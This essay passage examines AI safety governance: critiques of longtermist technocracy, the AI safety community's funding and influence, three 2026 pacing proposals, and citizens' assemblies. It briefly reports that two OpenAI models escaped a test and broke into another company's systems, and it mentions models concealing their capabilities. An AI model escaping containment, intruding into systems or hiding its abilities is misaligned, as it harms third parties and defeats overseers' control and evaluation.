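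Cremer and Kemp found it strange that people who blamed new technology for most catastrophic risk so rarely asked how to stop that technology. They noted that Ord's book recommends research on aligned AI rather than a delay or a ban. They cited the 1976 treaty against weather warfare as evidence that states can give up a technology. The treaty followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The precedent is encouraging, but weather weapons had never worked very well, so they were easier to give up. Cremer and Kemp's complaint is also out of date, since Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.

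Cremer and Kemp propose letting ordinary citizens judge what the researchers recommend. Assemblies would hear evidence, deliberate and vote, and policies would wait for their approval. Cremer and Kemp think this would produce better decisions as well as fairer ones. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. In Hong and Page's model, however, everyone wants the same thing and can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. People deciding about AI want different things, and nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe in advance.

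Cremer and Kemp argue more convincingly that voters restrain extreme decisions. It is hard to imagine an assembly sacrificing a billion living people for a slightly better chance of settling the galaxy. They observe that many people think citizens are, if anything, too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. That caution has also done harm, since Germany burned more coal after closing its reactors than it otherwise would have.

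### A community and its funders

Premise 4 is about influence. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) study how the AI safety community formed and how it sustains itself. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Each activity brings people to the others. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and then read safety papers posted on the same forums. Members also carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

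Much of this would describe any successful field. Climate scientists also recruit students, make forecasts and read one another's papers. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, alongside Gebru and Torres's article. The contributors helped review each other's work, as Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, explains in a conversation published by Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf says that earlier reviewers had pressed the authors not to write about power. That is a fair reason to find different reviewers, and much the same reason AI safety researchers had for building their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by doing so they shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

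Shazeda Ahmed makes a more specific criticism in the same conversation. When she presented the study, someone asked whether the community had disclosure rules like those for researchers funded by tobacco companies. Ahmed says she and her colleagues had instead found forum users advising each other to play down or leave out a project's connection with effective altruism. She doesn't say how common this was. But nondisclosure matters more than the size of the grants, because officials can allow for a funder's interests only if they know who the funder is.

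The grants were still large. Cremer and Kemp count $196 million in grants from Open Philanthropy for work on potential risks from AI up to December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk. The same funder gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Metcalf says that effective altruist and longtermist organisations spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He gives no source for the figure, but Politico had reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies.

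It is harder to establish whether the money changed policy. Jacobin makes the boldest claim, that longtermists were key players in President Biden's decision to restrict exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Some evidence supports this. Researchers at CSET had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, and its first director, Jason Matheny, worked in the White House before he went to RAND. But the administration said it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons, and politicians in both parties had been hawkish about Chinese technology for years. To show that longtermists made the difference, a critic would need evidence that the rules would have been weaker without them.

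The AI safety community's results in Congress look modest. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, sees the community's influence in a Senate group's plan for AI policy, which has a section on guarding against risks, but the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation. Hendrix recalls an episode that better illustrates what Habermas feared. At one of his forums on AI, Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room asking people for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Asking this treats the danger as something for invited guests to estimate, and leaves out what probability would be acceptable and to whom.

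### Three proposals from 2026

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The first 1,171 signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the work.

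*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) presents the statement as a demand to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories ask only for the means to slow down later. He admires how little a person has to believe to sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic, although he also thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

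The statement makes no explicit use of expected-value reasoning. The signatories give no probabilities and do not mention future generations. They say there is "a real risk" and that competition prevents anyone from dealing with it alone, an argument that someone who had never heard of longtermism could make.

The charge of technocracy still has some force here. Whoever designs the tools will determine which kinds of slowing down are possible, so the job is not only technical. A system for tracking the chips in data centres would let governments limit large training runs, but it would not help someone whose benefits a computer has wrongly stopped. The signatories say that society may need time, but not how anyone outside government and the companies would help decide when to slow down. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before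 the government gets involved.

Amodei went further in September. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as a first step towards coordination within the industry and then between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this step and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can discover things that a company would rather not publish. But unless she can publish them herself, or take them to someone with the power to stop a project, the company's managers still make the decision and the public doesn't know what there is to object to. The case for having her there doesn't depend on any estimate of future lives either. Banks have long had resident inspectors because bankers shouldn't be the only people to check their own books, though those inspectors,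 unlike the proposed evaluators, work for a public authority.

Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. If a company breaks its promise, an employee or a neighbour of a data centre can do little more than complain to the newspapers.

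This is closer to a private bargain than to rule by experts. Trump was elected, unlike the AI researchers, but Congress did not vote on the terms. Executives keep most of the power under all three proposals because they run the laboratories, and they would keep it even if everyone gave up expected-value reasoning. Critics can add that longtermist donors helped found some of those laboratories, which is a reason to blame the donors for the present arrangement, but changing it would take a law.

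### Whether the public would decide better

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe have asked for such laws. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, imposed by governments if necessary, and said that decisions about risking civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." In 2024 campaigners for AI safety helped to write a California bill on the largest AI models. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The Decoder says that the group Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also helped to organise the employees' statement. Elected politicians decided the bill's fate, which is far from technocracy, although well-funded experts did much to decide what the politicians voted on.

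Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending also defers to voters. It relies on cost-benefit rules that let the public's preferences limit what philosophers can ask for, though a critic may still dislike those rules.

Another reply is that nobody can do without experts, because citizens can't tell by discussion whether an AI model is concealing what it can do. Burrell doesn't deny this, but she objects to using the subject's complexity as a reason to let people with technical degrees make all the decisions. She says that if only technologists can regulate a system, perhaps people should use it in fewer places. Habermas also wanted to involve experts, preferring an arrangement in which scientists tell the public what is possible, the public tells scientists what it needs, and each side revises its view. The UN's climate panel works a little like this. Scientists write the reports and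 government delegates approve the summary line by line, but the scientists can refuse any change that would make it inaccurate.

The most serious reply is that democratic majorities neglect catastrophes too. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded presidents' parties for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. This gives politicians who want to be re-elected a reason to favor relief over preparation. Cremer and Kemp answer that voters won't tolerate dangers that could kill them, and that citizens who study a problem together often become readier to act, as assemblies on climate change have. Both sides may be right, since Healy and Malhotra studied ordinary elections, not assemblies. If so, the evidence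 supports adding assemblies to elections.

An American assembly would still represent only about 4% of the people whom an AI catastrophe would threaten, and no assembly can include anyone born in 2500. A philosopher in Oxford has no mandate from the unborn either, though longtermists sometimes treat these gaps as a reason to give people like themselves more say. The unborn might not share her views about posthuman life or the settlement of space. If she wants them represented, she has to persuade living voters to create a post for that purpose and then let someone else fill it. In 2015, Welsh legislators created a commissioner for future generations, who can review what public bodies do and tell them to think further ahead but cannot overrule them.
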